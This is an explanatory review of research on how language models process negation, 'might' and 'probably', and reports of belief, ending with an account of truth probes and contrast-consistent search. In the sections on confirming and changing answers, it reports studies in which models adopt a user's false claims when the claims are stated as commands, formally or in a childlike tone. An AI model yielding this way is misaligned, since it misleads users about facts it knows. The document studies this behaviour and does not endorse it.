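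Each of eight models answered the original and negated questions in separate queries. Yoon and colleagues then measured how often each model's answer changed under negation, counting only the questions it had answered correctly in their original form. The table gives these rates for three of the benchmarks and the average over all benchmarks. Llama and OLMo can't read images, so their averages cover four benchmarks.

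| Model | Recalled facts, PopQA (%) | Documents, PhantomWiki (%) | Pictures, GQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 26.8 | – | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8 | 66.4 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2 | 65.3 | – | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1 | 50.4 | 58.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 60.3 |
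| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |

When adding "not" made a correct answer wrong, the models still gave that answer in 37% to 71% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, but GPT-5.6 Luna did only about as well as the open-weight Gemma 3 12B.

The models did especially badly on RippleEdits, the other benchmark of recalled facts, where they complete sentences. A model that completes "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" with "association football player" is wrong, since that was his occupation. Llama changed its answer in only 13.5% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 43.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 51.0%.

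Models were more likely to repeat an answer they had given with more confidence, though the strength of this link varied between models. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the words in the original answer, which they could do for the six open models.

Models also repeated the original answer more often when it was the replacement they gave most often. Each model tended to give the same few replacements, so one that usually says "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital would be most likely to fail on France. On the recalled facts in PopQA and the other benchmarks, Gemma 3 12B changed 53% of its answers when its most common replacement differed from the original answer, and 34% when they were the same.

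### How models process "not"

To find out what happens inside the models, Yoon and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on both versions of a question and copied part of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer then moves towards that of the other version, the copied part carries some of the effect of "not". They applied this mainly to Gemma 3 12B, in cases where it had changed its answer. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the process is roughly as follows:

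1. In the early layers, information about "not" moves to the words that specify the kind of answer, "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, it reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Very little comes straight from the word "not". The resulting change in activations is similar for different questions, and Yoon and colleagues call it the negation signal.
3. Attention heads that had used the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" now draw on it less. In successful cases, one head's attention to such words fell from 36% to 9%.
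4. Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps cities in general likely.
5. A small group of neurons, the individual units within a layer, promotes a favoured city such as Paris. They tend to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was.

Removing the negation signal at one layer of Gemma 3 12B restored the original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% with the signal left in place. But the same intervention raised the rate only from 1% to 12% in Qwen and made no difference in Llama, so the evidence for a single signal comes mostly from Gemma.

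The evidence for the later steps is broader. Yoon and colleagues took cases in which a model had repeated its answer and artificially strengthened steps 3 and 5. The share of repeated answers fell from 100% to between 54% and 67% in the four models they tested. Altering random components had a much smaller effect. They conclude that the process also occurs when models fail, but too weakly to displace the original answer.

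This doesn't fully explain why models repeat confident answers more often. If the original answer were too strong to suppress, the attention heads that retrieve it should support it more in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues tested four models and found no such difference in three. In the fourth, Gemma 3 4B, the heads supported the original answer less in failures.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores that six open models gave to a right and a wrong next word. The models gave the right word the higher score for 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, which is close to chance. Adding "not" shifted the balance between the two words in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often the shift was too small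 to change the answer.

The two studies agree on much of the process. In both, information about "not" first moves to the phrase it negates and then, in the middle layers, to the end of the prompt. There, the model weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative.

The two studies disagree about where the alternative comes from. Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly construct a meaning for the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "not in Asia" promotes "America". They saw signs of this in over 80% of examples, and signs of suppression in over 30%. Yoon and colleagues found that the alternative is largely a default that the model doesn't reliably adjust to the answer it has to exclude. The prompts may explain the difference, since "not gas" has a natural opposite but "not the capital of Spain" has none, which leaves a model little to construct.

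The studies also explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortcut in which attention heads in later layers promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not". When they restricted what those layers could read, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures to a weak correction. Both could be right, since a shortcut can override a weak correction more easily. Applying each method to the other study's prompts would help settle this.

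Yoon and colleagues also contrast models with people. On classical accounts, people process negation by first bringing the original content to mind and then using it to work out what to exclude. The comparison is speculative, because they didn't test people on their questions and they cite later research suggesting that the two steps overlap.

### A failure of language or a failure of belief?

A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions may firmly believe that Madrid is Spain's capital but process "not" incorrectly. Most of the evidence favours this explanation over the possibility that the model has no stable belief about the capital.

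When a question is negated, models tend to repeat the answers they are most sure of. Weak beliefs don't explain this, because they would lead models to repeat the answers they are least sure of. A weak belief could even improve a model's score, since a model with no settled view might answer "Madrid" to a question and "Seville" to its negated form, and the benchmark would count the change as a success. To find out how many successes are accidental, researchers would have to measure how often answers change when they reword the question without negating it.

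The failures also occur when a picture supplies the answer, so an unstable memory can't be the cause in those cases. One question in a picture benchmark asks for the colour of a clean shirt, and its negated version asks what is not the colour. When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 39% of the time.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences more strongly under negation when it was more confident of the original answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new PopQA questions, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks, which weren't used in training. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, partly because the training also penalised changes to the original answers. The results still show that a model can get much better at processing "not" without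 learning new facts.

Some of the repeated answers may come from models treating the "not" as a mistake rather than failing to understand it. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question because almost anything would be a correct answer. A person might assume that the speaker had made a slip, and reply "Madrid" to be helpful. Yoon and colleagues told the screening model to ignore whether a question sounded natural, and they have no human answers for comparison. A prompt explaining that the "not" was deliberate would show how much of the repetition has this cause.

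Strong models seem able to reason correctly about negation when a task makes its meaning explicit. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow a specified meaning of "not" in small logic programs. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly concludes that a loop of statements linked by negation leaves the final answer undefined. A model can also understand a negation and still fail to act on it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes this distinction for instructions about what not to write, which models may fail to follow even though their activations partly suppress the forbidden content.

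A researcher could separate failures of language from failures of belief by asking about the same fact with and without "not". The table shows the results to expect from each kind of failure. The credences in its last row are invented.

| Test | Firm belief, "not" misprocessed | Unstable belief, "not" understood |
|---|---|---|
| "Which city is Spain's capital?" and other rewordings | Always Madrid | Varies |
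| "Is Barcelona the capital of Spain?" | No | Sometimes yes |
| "Name a city other than the capital of Spain." | A city other than Madrid | Sometimes Madrid |
| "What is not the capital of Spain?" | Often Madrid | Sometimes Madrid |
| Credence that Madrid is the capital, and that it is not | 0.97 and 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.40 |

Yoon and colleagues' question is the least informative of these, because both kinds of failure can produce "Madrid". The first three tests don't contain "not", so a model with a firm belief should pass them. But "other than" still requires the model to exclude an answer. A model that passes the first two tests but fails with "other than" as well as "not" has a more general problem with exclusion. In the last row, the unstable model's credences add up to 1 even though it is unsure of the fact, while the other model's add up to 1.87. So a sum of 1 is evidence that a model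 understands "not", but doesn't by itself show that it has a firm belief.

Misprocessing can explain a model's errors under negation only up to a point. On Geach's view, believing that Madrid is the capital and disbelieving the claim that it isn't are the same state of mind. If a model accepted the negated claim however the researcher worded it, its correct answers to the original question would be poor evidence that it believes Madrid is the capital.

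### Verdicts on a claim and its negation

Yes/no questions avoid the oddness of "What is not the capital of Spain?", but people in surveys tend to agree with an assertion whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* cites this effect as about 10%. People's answers to a claim and its negation may therefore also add up to slightly more than 1. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses "Is it false that" for some negated questions because other wordings can seem to invite a "yes".

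For factual claims, the study of German party positions by Lachenmaier and colleagues comes closest to the comparison needed, because it tested each position and its negation. The more recent studies cover logical inference and moral dilemmas instead. None of these studies compares yes/no answers with answers to questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" for the same facts.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave four small models 204 sets of premises from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems. They asked whether the premises entail a conclusion φ and, separately, whether they entail its negation. With P standing for the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", they calculated

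c = P(φ) + P(not-φ)

contradiction = max(0, c − 1)

A model that answers "No" to both questions gets a perfect contradiction score of 0. Qwen 2.5 3B came close, with an average of 0.025, but it gave a clear verdict on only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama gave one on 79.4% and contradicted itself on every problem. Answering "No" twice is correct when the premises imply neither the claim nor its negation, but only about a third of these problems are like that. For a plain fact, it is always wrong, because either the claim or its negation is true. A test of belief should therefore penalise sums below 1 as well as sums above it.

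Larger models can also give evasive answers. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same FOLIO problems in logical notation and asked for a verdict without written reasoning. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to 42% of the problems that had a definite answer, and Claude to 73%. They then asked about each conclusion and its negation, and used follow-up questions to resolve conflicts and "unknown" verdicts. Accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for GPT-5.2 and from 42% to 49% for Claude. The models may have been able to reach some verdicts that the single question didn't bring out. But this method used more than four queries per problem, and Huang and colleagues didn't check whether repeating the original question as often would have helped as much.

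Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a shop that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of agreement with the two versions, a consistent model should have

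p₀ + p₁ − 1 = 0

A model could reject both statements because it thinks the action is optional, but human annotators found only one such response in a sample of 198.

Across all the dilemmas, the average score was −0.54 for four small open models, which usually disagreed with both versions. It was +0.16 for four Chinese models and −0.08 for eight American commercial ones. The American models made large errors on particular dilemmas, which their almost consistent average hides. For example, 40% of the time they agreed that the repairman should rob the shop, but 98% of the time they disagreed that he should not.

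The models' explanations suggest that many of these reversals were errors in applying "agree" and "disagree" rather than signs of unstable moral views. The models had to give a verdict before their reasons, and the two conflicted in 13% of the sampled responses overall and 32% of those from the small open models. Elkins and Chun's automatic scoring wrongly counted 39 of the responses as support for the action, and in 25 of these the model's reasons opposed it. For instance, a model could disagree with "He should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. The explanation came after the verdict, so it may not reveal what produced the verdict, but a researcher who recorded only the verdict in such a case would have got the model's stated view backwards.

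Models seem to answer more consistently when they reason before giving a verdict. Elkins and Chun also measured how much each model's apparent support for an action varied across four framings, two of which changed something besides the negation. The spread was 0.47 for the ordinary version of xAI's Grok 4.1 and 0.20 for the version that reasons first. For the reasoning version, the sum of p₀ and p₁ was within 0.01 of 1.

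## Do models handle "might", "probably" and "I believe" correctly?

Negating a claim should reverse a model's answer to it. "Might" and "probably" should only weaken the claim, while "I believe" turns it into a claim about what someone thinks. If a model firmly believes a claim, a researcher can work out how it should respond to each of these changes.

### What "must" and "might" imply

Epistemic modals are used to make claims about what the evidence leaves open. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out the standard account, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. On this account, "It must be raining" means that it is raining in every world the evidence leaves open, and "It might be raining" means that it is raining in at least one.

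As long as the evidence hasn't ruled out the actual world, four relations hold for any plain claim p:

- "Must p" entails p, because whatever is true in every open world is true in the actual one.
- p entails "might p", because the actual world is one of the open worlds.
- "Might p" and "might not p" can both be true, because p may hold in some open worlds and not in others.
- "Might not p" is equivalent to "it is not the case that it must be that p".

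The table applies these relations to the Canberra example, taking the evidence to be what the model itself knows.

| Claim | Model sure it's Canberra | Model unsure | Model sure it isn't Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra must be the capital | Yes | No | No |
| Canberra is the capital | Yes | Undecided | No |
| Canberra might be the capital | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canberra might not be the capital | No | Yes | Yes |

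A model's credence in p should therefore lie between its credences in "must p" and "might p". Credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but credences in "might p" and "might not p" can add up to anything from 1 to 2. A researcher who expected the two "might" credences to add up to 1 would wrongly call an unsure model incoherent.

The best question for a belief test is probably "Might Sydney be the capital of Australia?", because a model that is sure the capital is Canberra should say no. "Might Canberra be the capital?" is less useful. The logical answer is yes, but people usually say "might" only when they are unsure, so a well-informed model could reasonably reply "No, it *is* the capital." The prompt should also make clear whose evidence counts, since Sydney might be the capital as far as a tourist who has never looked it up knows.

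Some linguists reject part of the standard account. Daniel Lassiter, for example, argues that "must p" requires only that p is almost certain, so p could still be false. For a fact as well known as Australia's capital, both accounts predict the same answers.

### Reasoning with "must" and "might"

Most experiments have tested a more basic ability, which is telling what follows from a sentence containing a modal. Holliday and colleagues asked 29 models questions of the form "From A together with B, can we infer C?" For each pattern of inference, they wrote 20 versions with ordinary words and 20 with nonsense words ("If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled"), where knowledge of the world wouldn't help.

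When models answered yes or no immediately, their accuracy on the patterns that logicians agree about ranged from 45% for Code Llama 13B, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 89.5% for Llama 3.1 405B. Many models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Claude 3 Opus, for example, improved from 74% to 90%.

The models generally got the link between "might not" and "not must" right. But nearly all of them accepted that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once. Nearly all also accepted that if the keys must be either upstairs or downstairs, then either they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs. That inference turns uncertainty about where the keys are into certainty about one place or the other. A model that reasons this way could give the wrong answers in the "unsure" column of the table even if it was unsure.

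Many models were also inconsistent. Suppose someone knows that the dog Fido is either inside or outside, but not which. If Fido isn't inside, he must be outside. But it is not the case that he must be outside, since he might be inside. It doesn't follow from these two premises that he is inside, but many models accepted inferences of this form. Some of the same models rejected the inference when "it is not the case that he must" became "he might not", although they treated the two phrases as equivalent.

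Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models were overgeneralising. "If p then q; not q; therefore not p" is valid for sentences without modals, and the version with "not the case that he must" has the same form. The version with "might not" doesn't look like that pattern, so the models judged it correctly. If this is right, the models were responding partly to the form of the sentences. The models date from 2023 and 2024, though, and the correct answers came from the judgements of philosophers and linguists, not from a test of ordinary speakers.

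### Fixed preferences for "yes" or "no"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July 2026, covers "probably" as well as "must" and "might". It contains 14,320 short prompts. One, for example, has the premise "Savir might be at the party" and a question about whether Savir will probably be there. Ten of its inference patterns are valid, such as from "must" to "probably" and from "probably" to "might". Three are invalid: from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certainly", and from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both A and B".

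The researchers asked about each inference in five forms ("Is it true that", "Is it correct that", "Is it valid to conclude that", "Does it follow that", and a direct question), each with a negated version. They ran 29 models, with written reasoning switched off where possible. To expose models that favour one answer, they calculated a "competence floor":

floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

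A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of about 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. The table shows the accuracy of six models on plain and negated questions, along with the floor.

| Model | Plain, "yes" correct (%) | Plain, "no" correct (%) | Negated, "yes" correct (%) | Negated, "no" correct (%) | Floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
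| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 37.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 49.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 76.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 23.9 | 71.0 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3 | 34.9 | 94.2 | 8.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 16.0 | 9.5 |

Qwen 3 0.6B answers "yes" to nearly everything, and DeepSeek-R1 32B usually does too. Other small models tend to answer "no". Even without the negated questions, only ten models do better than chance on both answers, so negation can't be the only cause. For models that favor one answer like this, a "yes" to "Canberra might be the capital" wouldn't be evidence of what they believe.

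The results for the strongest models only weakly support the researchers' broader conclusion that current models don't make basic inferences about probability consistently. Gemma 4 31B gets about 98% of plain questions right, and its low minimum score comes entirely from negated questions, where the benchmark's own answers are sometimes doubtful. For example, models are given the premise "Savir might be at the party" and asked whether it is false that Savir will probably be there. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct, but the premise leaves open whether Savir's attendance is probable, so neither answer follows. Gemma 4 31B was right almost every time when the question was explicitly about validity ("Is it valid to conclude that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that").

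The wording of the negation also made a large difference. Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% for questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% for the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its rate of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. "Does it not follow that" had the lowest accuracy of the five negated forms, at 29.2%.

Sonnet's score of 17.5% suggests that it consistently read the question differently from the researchers, since a model that was merely confused by "not" would score about 50%. "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" can be a way of asking for agreement, like "Savir might come, right?" On that reading, Sonnet's "yes" is the right answer. A belief test should therefore use "Is it false that" or "Is it incorrect that".

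Changing the content also had large effects, but these are just as hard to interpret. Sonnet rejected the step to "probably both" 96% of the time when the premises were about two people at one party. It rejected the step only 56% of the time when they were about one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. The benchmark treats these as the same inference, but someone who gives a presentation at an event also attends it, so "probably both" is a sensible conclusion in the second case.

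### Probability words as numbers

Asking for a number avoids the preference for "yes" or "no". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, from "impossible" to "certain".

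The models' numbers were also more symmetrical than people's. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. They added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people. This symmetry is convenient for a test that compares a model's answers about a claim and its negation.

The exception was "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37, though answers varied widely in both groups. Logically, "possible" is compatible with any probability above zero. If a model agrees that Sydney is possibly the capital, its answer may therefore reflect a remote chance or roughly even odds, so a researcher should also ask for a probability.

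These questions were about words on their own, but when the words describe a claim the model has a view about, that view can affect the probability it gives. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her flight will land around 6pm" and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Nobody could check these claims, and seven of the models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did.

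The researchers then used claims that were plainly true or false, such as statements about capital cities. When Maria calls a claim "likely", the word should convey the same confidence whether she is right or wrong. But the six best models' answers were 7 points lower on average when the claim was false, a much bigger difference than people showed. For "possible" the difference was 49.5 points, probably because the word conveys so little about the speaker's confidence that the models relied on their own confidence in the claim.

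The same thing can happen in ordinary writing. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two texts with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought a claim "probable". When the claim was that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination makes autism more likely, the headline mentioned a "possible link". The second headline misreports how confident the scientists were, though a careful editor might make the same change to avoid spreading a falsehood.

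### Confirming what a user believes

Suppose a user says, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia," and then asks, "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital?" This question is about the user, so the model's own knowledge shouldn't affect the answer. If the user instead asks, "Is Sydney the capital?", the question is about Australia, and the user's opinion should have almost no effect. A model can get the first question wrong by answering from its own belief about the capital, and the second by changing its answer because of what the user said. A test has to ask both questions to detect both errors.

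In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's own beliefs interfere with its answers about what the user believes. Their prompt, which Nguyen and Salim later borrowed, was "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Correcting a false X is normally helpful, but here it answers a question the user didn't ask. A model can always confirm the belief and then add the correction. Sometimes the belief itself matters, as when a psychiatrist needs an accurate record of a patient's false beliefs.

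The later journal version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones.

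The newer models could usually separate a person's belief from the facts, unless that person was the user. This suggests that the remaining failures come from a tendency to correct users rather than an inability to represent false beliefs.

The August 2026 extension by Nguyen and Salim supports this explanation. They tested ten open-weight models with 18 expressions and measured how much more accurate the models were on true claims than on false ones. The gap averaged 28 percentage points with "believe" and was larger with "I vaguely remember" (50) and "I am certain" (49). With "I seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did better when the claim was false.

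We would expect this negative gap if models were checking the fact. If a user seriously doubts something true, a model that checks it may reply "no", as if the user had no reason to doubt it. If the claim is false, the fact supports the user's doubt, so the model says "yes" and happens to be right. A general tendency to agree or disagree with users wouldn't produce this reversal.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and Salim used another model to classify a sample of it, and found that in about 43% of responses the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, 25% of these responses were correct, compared with 76% of the rest. The instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims for every type of expression they tested, and the opposite instruction lowered it.

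The 50-point gap for "vaguely remember" is harder to interpret. Linguists usually class "remember" as factive, like "know", so "Do I vaguely remember that Sydney is the capital?" presupposes that it is. Nobody can remember something that was never true, so "no" is a defensible answer. Even when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims with this expression reached only 62%, compared with 81% for the group that included "believe" and "think". The gap for "believe" is better evidence of intrusion because "believe" doesn't presuppose that the claim is true.

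In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or above when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points for false claims and hardly changed for true ones. The models may have taken "Am I 100% confident?" to mean "Should I be 100% confident?" None of the ten models tested was a leading commercial model, so the size of these effects in the strongest current systems is unknown.

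A model can also answer a question about belief correctly without thinking about the believer. Zheng and colleagues found that models generally judged sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. The pattern held when the sentences were reworded. But the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned G. E. Moore, the philosopher this paradox is named after, in more than 89% of their written reasoning. They seem to have recognised a famous example and applied what they had read about it. "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" is less famous, but now that the test is public, future models could learn its answer in the same way.

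### When the user's wording changes the answer

The opposite failure is for a model to know a fact and then give a different answer because of how a user expresses a false belief. The July 2026 study by Du and colleagues measured this for facts that each model had first answered correctly. Its 19 ways of expressing a falsehood varied in four respects:

- Form, such as a statement, a command or a question.
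- Evidence, such as an appeal to an authority, hearsay or a report of someone else's belief.
- Certainty, expressed with "definitely" or "might".
- Tone, such as formal, sarcastic or suited to a child.

For each of 16 models, the researchers ranked the expressions by how often the model adopted the falsehood, then looked for patterns that were consistent across models. Besides commands, the most persuasive expressions were those phrased as if for a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals.

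An appeal to the World Factbook is better evidence than a report of what someone's brother believes, so it is reasonable that the report was one of the least persuasive expressions. But neither should outweigh a fact as well known as the capital of France. A formal or childish tone is not evidence, so its effect is a clearer sign that models react to wording. The result for suppositions may not involve belief, because a model that says London is the capital after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may be going along with the supposition.

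Neither "definitely" nor presuppositions were reliably more persuasive than the average expression. By contrast, Bhalla and Gligorić found that models usually yielded more as users sounded more certain. The questions may explain the difference. Bhalla and Gligorić used moral and other contested questions, on which a confident opinion may carry more weight.

In both studies, commands swayed models but questions did not. In one of Bhalla and Gligorić's tasks, Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers. After a command that expressed high certainty, it was about 68 times as likely to choose an answer when nudged towards it as when nudged away. When the nudge was a question expressing the same certainty, its direction made almost no difference. Models may treat a command as an instruction about what to answer, in which case their choice is weak evidence of which answer they think is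 better.

Du and colleagues also found that larger Llama and Gemma models adopted fewer falsehoods than smaller ones, but the Qwen models trained to follow instructions did not improve with size. Training models to follow instructions usually made them adopt fewer falsehoods, but it made Qwen 3 8B adopt the user's falsehoods about 18 percentage points more often.

### Testing for both failures together

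In Nguyen and Salim's data, after a user said "I believe that X" with a false X, Llama 3.1 8B confirmed that the user believed X 59% of the time. When the question was instead "Is it true that X?", it correctly said no 83% of the time. With this wording, the model's own view of the facts distorted its report of the user's belief more often than the model endorsed the user's false claim. Some of the remaining 17% may also have been facts the model didn't know, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no question without the user's statement.

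An experiment on the same model suggests that reducing one failure needn't make the other much worse. Nguyen and Salim weakened the model's attention to the false claim while it answered. Its accuracy in confirming the belief rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy on whether the claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. The same change had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models.

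A fuller test would ask the model whether each fact is true, first with no user statement in the prompt and then after the user has stated a false belief about it. It would also ask what the user believes. The test would vary the expression, as Du and colleagues did, and include other people's beliefs as well as the user's. A model with a stable belief should give the same answer about the fact both times, whatever the expression, and still report correctly that the user disagrees.

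## Do truth probes still work when sentences are negated, questioned or placed in context?

A model can answer a negated question wrongly even when it encodes the fact, so its answers are an imperfect guide to its beliefs. A truth probe instead uses the model's activations to classify statements as true or false. If a probe can separate true negated sentences from false ones, a model that wrongly rejects "Paris is not in Australia" may have the right information and fail to use it. But a probe's output can also depend on wording, so researchers have to test it on changed sentences too.

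### How a truth probe is trained and scored

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train their probes in a typical way. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. A model reads each sentence, and the researchers record its activations at the final full stop, where it can draw on all the earlier words. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer produces 4,096 numbers at that position. Let h be these numbers after subtracting their average over the training sentences. The probe computes

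p(true) = σ(w · h)

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights. To compute w · h, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true sentences score high and false ones score low. The resulting w is the truth direction for that layer. A simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe, sets w to the average activations of the true sentences minus those of the false ones.

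Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means every true sentence outranks every false one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. A value of 0 means every false sentence outranks every true one, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly but with the labels reversed.

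AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives true sentences 0.9 and false ones 0.8 has an AUROC of 1, although it classifies every sentence as true. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean the probe's outputs are accurate credences.

Two controls help show where a probe's high score comes from. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Their probes' AUROC on sentences about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes depended on something the model had learned in training. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the sentences' wording alone, without a language model. Their accuracy was 46% on sentences about cities, about the same as guessing, but 99% on sentences saying that one number is larger than another, presumably because a sentence that begins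 "Ninety-five is larger than" is usually true. A truth probe's success on the number sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model represents truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labelled sentences learns to predict the labels, which show what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the rule that a claim and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. It has four steps:

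1. Turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word comes last.
4. Train a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, choosing the weights that minimise a loss, or penalty.

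For each question, the loss is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe output 0.5 every time. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents this by penalising the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The table shows the loss for some invented values.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
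|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The third row is perfectly coherent, but training pushes the probe away from it towards the fourth or fifth. If a model were 60% sure of an answer, the probe's output would therefore still be near 0 or 1, so these outputs aren't credences. The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe's direction is "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one.

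Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one label) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. UnifiedQA's activations still carried correct information that its answers no longer reflected.

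CCS trains its probe to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. It therefore can't be used to check whether the model's own credences in the two are coherent, because a sum of 1 may reflect only the probe's training.

### Why coherence doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. For example, a probe that tracks whether a question is about animals could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every animal question, and do the reverse for all other questions. In every pair, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is 0, even though the probabilities don't depend on whether the answers are right.

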